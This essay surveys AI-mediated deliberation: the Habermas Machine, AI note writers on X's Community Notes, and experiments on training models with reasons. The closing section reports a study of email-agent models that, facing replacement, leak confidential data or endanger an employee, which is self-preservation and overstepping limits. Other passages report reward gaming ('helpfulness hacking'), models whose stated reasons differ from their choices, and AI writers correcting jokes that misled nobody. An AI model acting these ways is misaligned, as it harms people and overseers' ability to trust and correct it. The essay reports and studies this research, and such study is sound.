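In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) turned this method into a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who thinks people must argue with one another to find valid norms. It replaces the welfare function with a vote. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, and the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, picks the winner. Members then privately criticize the winning statement, the system writes revised versions, and they choose again. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

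Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a welfare function has to assume the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's, and that people may gain influence by exaggerating. Ranking avoids the need for this comparison and limits the influence gained by exaggerating, but it protects dissenters less. When choosing between two drafts, the Schulze method follows the majority, so it would pick draft X in the table above even though one member strongly rejects it. The Habermas Machine therefore does not optimize for a shared verdict in the strict sense, even though its purpose is to find common ground.

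The study had 5,734 participants in all, including those who supplied training data. These were its main experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI against human mediators | 439 | Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time |
| Critique and revision | 1,692 | Members preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time |
| Revision with or without the critiques | 245 | Members ranked statements higher when the AI had read their critiques |
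| Reading other members' opinions, with no group statement | 372 | No change in agreement within groups |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Agreement within groups rose, as in the main experiments |

The human mediators were randomly chosen participants whom the researchers trained and offered a bonus for winning statements, so professional mediators might have done better. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The AI's advantage may therefore have come more from better writing than from fairer treatment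 of the members.

The experiment on critiques is more convincing. People might prefer a revised statement simply because they worked on it, so the researchers had everyone write critiques but withheld them from the AI in some cases. People still ranked the versions that used the critiques higher.

To measure changes of mind, the researchers asked members before and after deliberation whether they agreed with a plain position, such as "Taxes are too high". They defined group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. When one person joins a majority of four, the score rises by 40 points, so the average change is roughly equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

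Group agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions, which suggests that the group statement helped. But these people never talked to each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than discussion. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so having any mediator propose a joint statement may be what matters.

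Minority opinions had more influence on the statements revised after critiques than on the initial ones. The researchers used software that represents text as numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Members' own views still moved more often toward the majority, which grew in about 30% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

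For the virtual citizens' assembly, a specialist organization recruited 200 people who matched the UK population. They met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that an ordinary assembly hears. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review, describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but only these 200 were recruited to be representative. Views on Brexit did not change, but opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.

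### Verdict, wording or justification

Members gave each statement a single rating for whether they personally agreed with it, even though it could contain a position, several reasons and a list of qualifications. Three examples from Bakker and colleagues show how differently these parts can combine.

One group considered whether to ban smoking in the home. One member opposed a ban because nobody could enforce it, two opposed it mainly because the home is private, and one wanted to ban smoking everywhere to relieve the health service. The model generated a statement that the home is a private space, so smoking there should stay legal. The two members who cared about privacy strongly agreed, the one who had written about enforcement only somewhat agreed, and the one who wanted a ban somewhat disagreed. The statement gave only one of the reasons that members had for opposing a ban. Including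 the enforcement reason might have won stronger agreement from the member who gave it, though one case can't establish that.

One participant wanted lower speed limits, partly because fast driving causes pollution. The model's statement called the present limits appropriate, contrary to this participant's view, but kept part of the reason by recommending that drivers be taught about pollution. In its statement on housing subsidies, the model copied one member's opinion almost word for word, including a remark about not wanting "a handout to the idle". Anyone who approved of that statement because of the policy would also appear to endorse the remark.

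The model had learned to include reasons because Bakker and colleagues told participants that a high-quality statement should justify its position, then trained the model on the statements participants rated highly. Giving reasons is sensible in public debate, but it works against incompletely theorized agreement. To measure the effect, researchers could show some members the position alone and others the same position with one faction's reasons, then compare approval rates.

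The ratings of plain positions before and after deliberation measure verdicts, and they are the best evidence that some people came to agree on what to do. Neither study asked members to rate the considerations behind their views, so neither can show whether members came to share reasons.

Wording also mattered. In surveys after each round of the 2024 study, participants reported no change in their view 60% of the time, but 67% of the time they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least a quarter of cases, people reported no change but still preferred the group statement. It may have put their view better than they could, or been broad enough to fit what they already believed.

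### Whether vagueness could explain approval

An easy way to win approval is to ask for less. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026), a study of treaty negotiations, uses a number to represent how much a proposal demands. Each country vetoes any proposal above its limit, so the lowest limit determines what can pass. A proposer who faces a veto can reduce the demand until nobody objects. Similarly, a language model that revises statements to win approval can make them vaguer. Everyone might approve of "References should be honest and fair to applicants", but an assistant couldn't use it to decide what to do about the letter that omits a theft.

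Some of the evidence counts against this explanation. The outside panel found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones, and vague statements would probably have done worse on both. The rise in group agreement was also measured from ratings of plain positions, so vague wording in a statement cannot directly explain it.

But a clear paragraph can still leave the hard decision unmade, and neither study checked whether members would apply a statement in the same way. For this reason, *Agora* (2026), a project that teaches people to find consensus with simulated citizens, scores a statement's quality separately from its support. Its example of a popular but poor statement is "the wage should be fair". Tessler and colleagues (2026) concede that maximizing approval in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

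Researchers could test whether a statement is too vague by asking each member who approves it what it implies in several concrete cases. If members approve a statement about fair wages but name very different amounts, they have agreed only on an abstract principle. Developers would need such a test before turning approved statements into training data, because the reward model will also have to score concrete cases.

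### Critics and replies

Bakker and colleagues raised the objection about fluency themselves. They said they didn't know exactly why people preferred the model's statements, which may have been more sensible or better written in general, and they worried that people might use quality as a stand-in for agreement. The test with omitted opinions and the later test with withheld critiques show that content mattered, since the same system wrote the statements in each comparison. Neither test shows how much of the 56% preference over human mediators was due to style.

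Other critics object that members never exchange reasons with each other. They see only the statements the machine writes from everyone's opinions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a way to rate how democratic an AI system is, credits the rounds of critique with encouraging people to think but calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes the philosophical version of this objection to Volpe, who argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. A machine that optimizes for consensus may therefore conflict with the theory of the philosopher it is named after.

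Tessler and colleagues reply that people may write more honestly in private mediation, where they don't have to worry about what the others will think, and that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints. They accept that the process does little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy may fail in practice if the people who agreed to it don't trust one another. They say it is an open empirical question whether a good joint proposal needs trust and empathy between participants.

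Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the 2024 result is "underdetermined" because high approval could mean that people integrated one another's perspectives, or that the model produced a framing acceptable to all of them. To tell these apart, Flechtner suggests using the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people's agreement on considerations matches their agreement on what to do.

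That would be a useful addition, but a low score would not make the agreement worthless, because people who reach the same verdict for different reasons also get lower scores on the index.

Another criticism is that the statements may reflect little common ground. Tessler and colleagues answered in 2024 that people may endorse a statement as the fair outcome of a discussion, a "settled disagreement", without sharing every view in it. In 2026 they added that a statement might usefully describe agreement on one point and disagreement on another. This is a good reply if the aim is to prepare for further debate or a vote. But it creates a problem for reward models, because everyone could approve "Some of us would write this letter and others would not" as an accurate description, which would leave no verdict to train on. A developer would have to ask separately whether a statement is fair to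 the discussion and whether the assistant should act on it.

### Extensions since 2024

Later projects have mostly changed the task. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) has a language model write separate statements for groups of like-minded people. Each statement must meet a minimum length and take "a single, clear stance" instead of listing several viewpoints. These rules make empty statements less likely, but a set of clear positions doesn't give a developer one answer that every group accepts.

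*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two preregistered trials, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, in which a chatbot joined ten-minute live discussions and raised arguments the group had not considered. The discussions covered more arguments as a result. This system helps people exchange reasons and leaves any agreement to them, so it avoids the main complaint about the Habermas Machine. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) is closer to the original task but very small. Chatbots drafted agreements for two students, and ChatGPT needed only one or two attempts. None of these projects repeated the comparison with human mediators.

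To include more people, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then combine the statements in two further rounds. People could inspect the result at every level. But if 100 of the residents held an unpopular view and were spread evenly, one per table, every table's statement might leave that view out, and it would then be missing from the later rounds.

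*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for participants to save them time. Flechtner's experiments give reason for caution. In 1,320 simulated discussions among five AI agents, the agents' initial views were only about a third as varied as those of people in real assemblies. Giving the agents personas based on real participants made their views more varied than people's, but discussion still didn't bring their reasons and choices into closer alignment. Flechtner used general-purpose models without training them on individual people's ratings, so the results apply more to AI representatives than to the Habermas Machine's reward model. In the 2024 study, that small specialized model outperformed a much larger general one.

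In January 2026, Tessler and colleagues still described most public uses as possibilities, including use by school boards and neighborhood associations and in treaty negotiations. People may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. Those who do join may behave differently when a real decision is at stake. The Habermas Machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and a frequent user could learn which exaggerations change the final statement.

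## Community Notes: AI writers judged by raters who usually disagree

The social media platform X runs Community Notes, a program in which volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context to it. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Their approval therefore determines which notes millions of people read, whereas approval in the Habermas Machine experiments had little effect outside them. The program began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems. Since September 2025, X has also accepted notes written by AI, although only humans rate them. By May 2026, AI was writing about half of the notes on display, so the program is a large test of what AI produces when it needs approval from both sides of a political divide.

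### The bridging algorithm

Raters mark each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X then fits a formula to all the ratings, which Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give as

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

- r_un is the rating the formula predicts when user u rates note n.
- μ is a baseline for how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
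- i_u is the leniency of this particular rater.
- f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is whatever approval remains after the other terms have explained as much as they can. This is the note's helpfulness score, and X displays the note if it is high enough.

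The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone, with no information about raters' politics. The scale it finds closely follows political ideology, with the left at the negative end.

Suppose a note has 80 raters at −1 and 20 at +1, all of average leniency, and the baseline is 0.5. Here are three constructed notes:

| Note | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right | Average of all 100 raters | Viewpoint (f_n) | Helpfulness score (i_n) |
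|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

For note A, the formula requires 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 1.00 for raters on the left and 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0.10 for raters on the right. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.05. The left loves note A, and its average rating is higher than note B's, but B scores five times as high because both sides moderately like it.

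Note C shows that the formula is not quite a shared-verdict target. The right likes C less than B, yet C scores higher because the left's preference for C over B is stronger. In this example, the score is the average of the two sides' ratings minus the baseline, and each side counts equally however many raters it has. Group-aware consensus would also put C first, while a target based on the least approving group would choose B.

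X makes the test stricter in two ways. First, the algorithm fits the formula with a penalty on large values, which Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, report is five times heavier on the helpfulness score than on the viewpoint. Suppose that only raters at −1 have seen a note and all of them call it helpful. The algorithm could attribute their approval to the note being good or to it leaning left. The penalty is smallest when the algorithm assigns 0.08 of the extra approval to helpfulness and 0.42 to viewpoint, so the note can't score well until people on the right approve of it too. Second, a separate filter holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarized, even if most of those ratings are favorable. Purnell (2026) describes this filter in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank.

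The viewpoint scale has only one dimension, so the algorithm can miss disagreements along other dimensions, much as Polis can miss differences in people's reasons.

### A proposal to use the score as a reward

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed in 2025 that developers train language models on this kind of approval. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. It changes ordinary RLHF as follows:

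1. A reward model learns to predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note.
2. The developer puts the predicted ratings into the bridging formula and calculates the draft's expected helpfulness score.
3. That score becomes the reward for training the language model.

If the reward model predicted the ratings in the table, draft A would score 0.05 and draft B 0.25, so training would make notes like B more common. The first step resembles the DeepMind reward model that predicted each group member's approval, and Michiel Bakker worked on both projects. Because the reward model treats each kind of user separately until the second step, a large group can't outvote a small one by supplying more data.

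Li and colleagues warn that if ratings don't perfectly track accuracy, a model that maximizes them may learn to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". They also expect a model trained only on the predicted score to settle into a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so they suggest giving it extra reward for notes that try a new style or line of research. In their plan, people would still rate every note before X displayed it, so a flaw in the reward model alone could not get a note shown to the public.

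### How X built its own writer

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, an open-source system from the team that runs Community Notes. One of its two language models is CN Grok, a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data. Three of the people behind the 2025 proposal also worked on this system.

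Miller and colleagues don't say that CN Grok was trained with the 2025 method. They write that the training used "inputs about what people previously found helpful" so that the model would write helpful notes. They don't name a training algorithm or a reward, so the team may have had CN Grok imitate notes that earned approval, rewarded it for a predicted bridging score, or done something else. CN Grok is therefore an example of training on community approval, but not a known test of the 2025 method.

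The rest of the system depends on approval in ways that Miller and colleagues do describe. One model, trained on past outcomes, predicts which posts are likely to receive a note that raters approve, and the system skips many of the others. CN Grok and an ordinary Grok model then research each remaining post and draft notes, unless they decide the post doesn't need one. The drafts go through several filters, including a Grok model trained to predict whether raters will approve a note and a filter that compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. After the system submits a note, another model monitors the ratings, which arrive sorted into three ranges of viewpoint, and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

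Most of the notes the system drafts never reach a rater. In June 2026, the largest stream of candidate posts contained 682,889. The system selected 116,649 of them, drafted notes for 76,787, submitted notes for 8,981 and had a note displayed on 946.

With this much filtering, the system might do well even if CN Grok's special training added little. Miller and colleagues evaluate the system as a whole, so their results can't separate the effect of the training from that of the filtering. But on a random 10% of posts, the system could submit a note from the ordinary Grok model alongside CN Grok's. Comparing the two notes' ratings would show what the training added, at least for drafts that passed the filters.

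### More notes, mostly from a few writers

Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes. The combined number of human and AI notes displayed per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

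These figures come from X's own staff, but outsiders found something similar in the program's public data. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. The 86% figure is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how many notes there would have been without AI. If the Community Writer still wrote 52% of displayed notes in September, everyone else combined wrote about a tenth fewer displayed notes than a year earlier. Some AI notes may therefore have replaced human ones, although Purnell found that the number of notes people wrote held steady through early 2026.

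Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumors for several cycles, built her own AI note writer. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. The Community Writer has to follow the same rules as any outside writer, and raters can reject whatever it proposes. But raters can't approve a note that nobody has written, so X, which writes half the successful notes, has a good deal of influence over which posts get corrected.

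### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Purnell compared 31,464 AI notes with 392,451 human notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, and found that X displayed AI notes twice as often. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a field trial in which their own AI writer submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

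| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Purnell: notes displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Purnell: approved, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker: notes displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: helpfulness score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The two studies disagree about whether X displays AI or human notes more often. AI writers can submit notes only on posts that users have flagged, and good AI writers choose posts where a note is likely to succeed. Human volunteers write about any post, including ones they consider accurate. Much of the AI notes' two-to-one advantage in Purnell's data may therefore come from the choice of posts. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but their AI notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm tends to give lower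 scores to notes with few ratings.

The last row of the table corrects for this by counting only people who rated every note on a post. Among these raters, AI notes did slightly better. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 16% of cases and the human note in 13%.

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes appeal to people across the political spectrum, but in one of their models the advantage of AI notes over human ones varied with raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, it was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. That is still a good result for a bridging system, because right-leaning raters did not like AI notes less than human ones, but it is weaker evidence that AI notes offered something both sides particularly wanted.

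Their AI writer also used general-purpose models not trained on Community Notes ratings, except for a final quality check supplied by X. Ordinary instructions, such as asking for sources from across the political spectrum, were enough for it to match human volunteers. Training for approval is worth its risks only if it produces better results than these instructions do.

### Claims that the two sides dispute

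Most notes never appear. Chuai and colleagues found that X had displayed 10% of the 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024. Often the reason is too few ratings. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for display. Other notes get plenty of ratings but fail because the two sides disagree.

This happened after the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, as DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026). The Associated Press's automated feed added new votes for one group of candidates and, sixty seconds later, for another group that included the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. Somebody took a screenshot between the two updates, and posts soon claimed that Pratt had received none of 24,000 new votes. Many people took this as proof of fraud. The county's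 records showed that Pratt had received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival, and a federal prosecutor in the Trump administration publicly called the claim false.

DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts that had about 25 million views between them. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the rumor, but X displayed none of them. Nearly all had enough ratings but were stuck because raters could not agree. One side's refusal to accept a documented fact was enough to block every correction. The bridging requirement also blocked eight false notes that defended the rumor.

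When raters deadlock, X shows no note. Public justification theory has a similar fallback in the presumption of liberty. A chatbot has no such fallback, since a user who asks whether Pratt received any votes will get some kind of reply. But showing no note isn't neutral, because it left the rumor uncorrected wherever people saw it. A chatbot trained to say only what both sides accept might similarly learn to call the count "disputed", which would misdescribe the evidence.

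Community Notes did little better across the 2026 midterm campaign as a whole. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found that 93.1% of the false election claims it identified on X had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). This figure combines posts whose notes were deadlocked with posts on which nobody wrote a note or too few people rated one. DiResta's experience with the AI writer suggests that better drafting won't be enough, because raters often didn't approve accurate, neutrally worded corrections on partisan subjects.

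Rewarding approval may make the gap worse. The model that selects posts for the Community Writer learns from whether past posts received a successful note. If notes on election rumors usually deadlock, the model may learn to skip those rumors. X also ties an AI writer's daily limit to its success rate. A writer with a success rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Deadlocked notes with ten or more ratings count against that rate, so an AI writer that takes on disputed claims may be allowed fewer notes on every topic.

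However, in Purnell's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects and 5.7% of human ones, so AI may widen the set of political claims people can agree on. The 88.8% success rate is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it excludes every note that the polarization filter blocked. A fair measure of performance on disputed subjects would have to include those notes.

### Approval that changes after display

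X keeps collecting ratings after a note appears and removes the note if its score drops too far. Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Notes about health or politics and notes on posts by influential users were more likely to disappear.

Showing a note publicly changes who rates it and how. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note became public, with more support from people who shared the note writer's views and more negative ratings from people who opposed them. Chuai and colleagues estimated who had similar views from past rating patterns, and their simulations suggest that opponents' ratings caused many of the removals. Some opponents may have spotted real errors, and others may have wanted to remove a correction that hurt their side, but the ratings alone aren't always enough to tell which.

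These data end in July 2024, before AI writers joined, but they matter to anyone who trains a model on such verdicts. A note that ten early raters approve might count as a success at first and a failure days later. Training on only the first status would teach the model to satisfy the early raters, while training on only the final status may teach it to avoid notes that provoke a backlash, even correct ones. Keeping the full rating history, including the raters' estimated viewpoints, would at least let the developer see which of these is happening.

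### Accuracy and style

The best evidence that bridging selects accurate notes is a 2024 study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines, which Miller and colleagues cite. It found 97% of the notes it examined entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues also cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But the vaccine study covered notes that people wrote on a subject with a large scientific literature, so it can't show how accurate notes are when they're written by an AI that has learned what raters like.

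The newer comparisons mostly measure what raters think of accuracy. In Li and Bakker's trial, raters could give reasons for their ratings. On posts with both kinds of notes, they called AI notes incorrect in 24.0% of critical ratings and human notes incorrect in 22.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Purnell also found nearly identical rates. AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sources, scoring 3.48 on a five-point scale of factual reporting compared with 3.21 for human notes, although Li and Bakker could rate only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human ones. A note can also misread a reliable source. If an AI became good at writing persuasive errors, raters would be unlikely to notice, so measuring this risk requires experts to check a random sample of displayed AI notes.

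AI writers make mistakes. In October 2025, one proposed a note wrongly stating that a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes this case and others that raters also blocked, including a note that treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in 2021. During the Los Angeles rumor, an X tool that drafts notes for people to revise confirmed that the misleading screenshot was genuine but missed that the claim about it was false. It later corrected itself. Human review kept the error off the post in all these cases, but it couldn't stop people from sharing a draft.

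Evidence on blandness is thinner. Raters in the field trial were less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% of critical ratings, compared with 22.3% for human notes). They were about equally likely to say that AI and human notes addressed the claim, so the neutral tone did not come from avoiding the subject. The AI notes were also longer and harder to read. Li and colleagues feared that AI notes would all become alike, which a comparison of average AI and human notes doesn't measure. The Community Writer is a better test case, because it was built to win approval and rejects drafts that resemble recent failures. Researchers could test whether its notes have become more similar to one another since September 2025.

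A dull style also matters less in a fact-check than elsewhere, because readers want a correction to be short, clear and neutral. They might want other qualities in a eulogy or a political speech, and an assistant trained to offend nobody could be of little use in writing one.

### From factual context to moral judgment

Community Notes asks raters for a judgment that people with different moral views can often share. A socialist and a libertarian may disagree about who should be mayor but have the same reason to accept the county's vote count. Even then, raters failed to agree in the Los Angeles case. Their agreement about hoaxes and miracle cures therefore gives little reason to expect agreement about euthanasia, or about how honest an assistant should be when honesty harms its user.

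The program tends to keep moral judgments out of notes. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which AI drafts and then revises in response to people's suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. The AI was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and it rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. This is sensible for a fact-checking program, but it means the notes contain few of the disagreements that would test a moral version of the method.

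The judgment closest to a moral one is whether a post needs a note at all, and AI does worse on it. In the field trial, 36.6% of critical ratings for AI notes called the note unnecessary, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Purnell also found that AI writers corrected jokes, satire and opinions, often accurately, even though nobody had been misled. Raters can also call a note unnecessary for different reasons. One may think the post is obviously a joke, while another believes the false claim and doesn't want it corrected. Both ratings lower the note's score in the same way.

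The two reference letters differ in this way. If someone posted the false letter, a note saying the company had never employed the applicant could win approval from all three groups, since they would only have to accept the company's records. If someone posted the letter that leaves out the theft, a note mentioning the theft would be just as accurate, but raters would have to decide whether the reader needed to know about it, which the groups already disagreed on.

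## Training experiments with and without reasons

A reward model trained on pairwise choices usually has no reasons to consult, unlike a lower court applying a plurality decision, so it judges new cases by whatever pattern it learned from the choices. In 2026, several teams studied how much this matters by keeping the verdicts in a model's training data the same and changing the accompanying reasons. Most trained an assistant directly rather than a reward model, but both kinds of model have to extend verdicts to new cases.

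### What cheese preferences can teach

In the simplest experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) used chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from favoring cheap, widely available things, from favoring American things, or just from liking cream cheese, and the chats don't show which.

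The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote two specifications, which were in effect short AI constitutions. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by American culture.
2. They generated documents discussing each specification, and trained one copy of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on each set. This stage is called midtraining because it comes after a model's general training on text and before the fine-tuning that makes it an assistant.
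3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same cheese chats.
4. They asked both copies about subjects that the chats never mentioned.

The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on the American documents took more pro-American positions on politics. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats also contributed.

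Other researchers got weaker results. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models. They were concerned that documents praising American culture might make a model pro-American by themselves, without changing what it learned from the cheese chats. To check, they measured how far the chats moved a model that had the documents, and subtracted how far the same chats moved a model that did not:

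(documents and chats − documents only) − (chats only − neither).

A positive number means that the documents changed what the model learned from the chats. Across twelve tests, one for each of two values in six models, the number was clearly positive in six, marginally positive in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. Their Llama model showed the effect for American culture but not for affordability. Baines and colleagues lacked some of the original data and trained each model only once, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it suggests that an explanation changes what some models learn from a set of verdicts and has no effect on others.

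### Two motives for one choice

Baines and colleagues also built a larger test in an invented world, where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk could follow a charter, which requires sharing work fairly among qualified crews regardless of price, or it could hire the cheapest crew. The researchers wrote 8,192 training examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, then tested the clerk on voyages where the motives conflict. In some versions, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that only one motive could explain.

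These are the results for their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air. Each cell gives the share of choices that followed the charter, then the share that went to the cheapest crew. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples fit only profit | 2% of examples fit only the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
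| Unrelated text | 37%, 55% | 5%, 92% | 77%, 9% |
| About the charter | 90%, 7% | 13%, 82% | 92%, 5% |
| About profit | 5%, 92% | 0%, 62% | 38%, 46% |

The model with unrelated documents resembles a reward model that has learned from verdicts alone. After thousands of correct choices, it still had no consistent motive. The result also depended on the underlying model, since a smaller one, Gemma 3 12B, chose the cheapest crew 69% of the time after similar training. In cases the verdicts don't cover, a model apparently falls back on tendencies that none of the annotators judged.

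An explanation almost completely determined which motive the model followed, but only when the examples fitted both motives. Adding 164 examples that favored profit cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, even though the model had trained on 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the charter. In the reverse case, examples that favored the charter weakened the profit motive from 92% to 46% without quite reversing it.

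A model can learn more from a few judgments on cases where the reasons conflict than from thousands on cases where they agree. This means a few careless labels could also undo what the model learned from an explanation that every group had accepted.

A developer might not notice if that happened. Of the two charter-trained models in the middle row, one followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. Yet they had similar knowledge of its rules and were about equally likely to state that they put rules before profit. Asking a model for its reasons is therefore a poor test of which reasons guide its choices.

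Reinforcement learning weakened the explanations further. Another model, Gemma 4, when trained on the charter documents, followed the charter only eight percentage points more often than the comparison model, and both models usually hired the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew anyway.

### A lie that saves a refugee

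The three groups in the reference-letter case all refuse to write that an applicant held a job he never held. Suppose a user now asks for a letter falsely saying that a refugee worked at the company for three years. The letter would let her stay in the country, and without it the government will deport her to a place where she would probably be killed. No employer will ever rely on the letter.

Those who believe lying is wrong may still refuse. Those who objected because a bad hire would harm employers have lost their objection, and now have a strong reason to write the letter. The religious group may split, because some believers take the commandment against false witness to forbid every lie, while others think it forbids only false testimony that harms a neighbor. With some invented approval rates, the shared-verdict target looks like this:

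| Response | Object to lying | Worry about harm | Religious group | Lowest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the letter | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Refuse | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

The target gives both responses the same low score, so it doesn't help choose between them. A third response might do better, such as helping the refugee find a lawyer or writing a truthful letter of support. A developer should include such options among the answers that people judge. But if only the false letter would save her, people who worry about harm have little reason to be satisfied with a truthful one.

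A reward model trained on the earlier refusals will score one response higher than the other. It may well favor refusing, because its training data includes many false references that people rejected, and this one contains the same false statement. That would match the view of the people who object to lying, even though the groups never agreed to refuse in this case. Or the model may have learned that harm is what matters, and favor writing the letter. The dispatcher experiment suggests that the outcome could depend on the model's earlier training or on a few examples that nobody thought important.

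The developer could ask the groups about the refugee directly, but the groups would disagree. To add their judgments to the training data, the developer would have to choose whose verdict to use, and training on shared verdicts was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

### Rules, explanations and subrules

Li and colleagues then tested whether explanations could prevent serious misconduct. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to stop this through harmful actions, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no tools or long email threads, so the test was out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

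| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68% | 54% |
| Added conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then those conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar figures for the last row, 3% and 11%. But the protection was fragile here too. When they retrained Qwen2.5 with 2% of the good examples replaced by bad ones, misconduct rose from 6% to 31%, though this was still much lower than the 65% they found without the documents.

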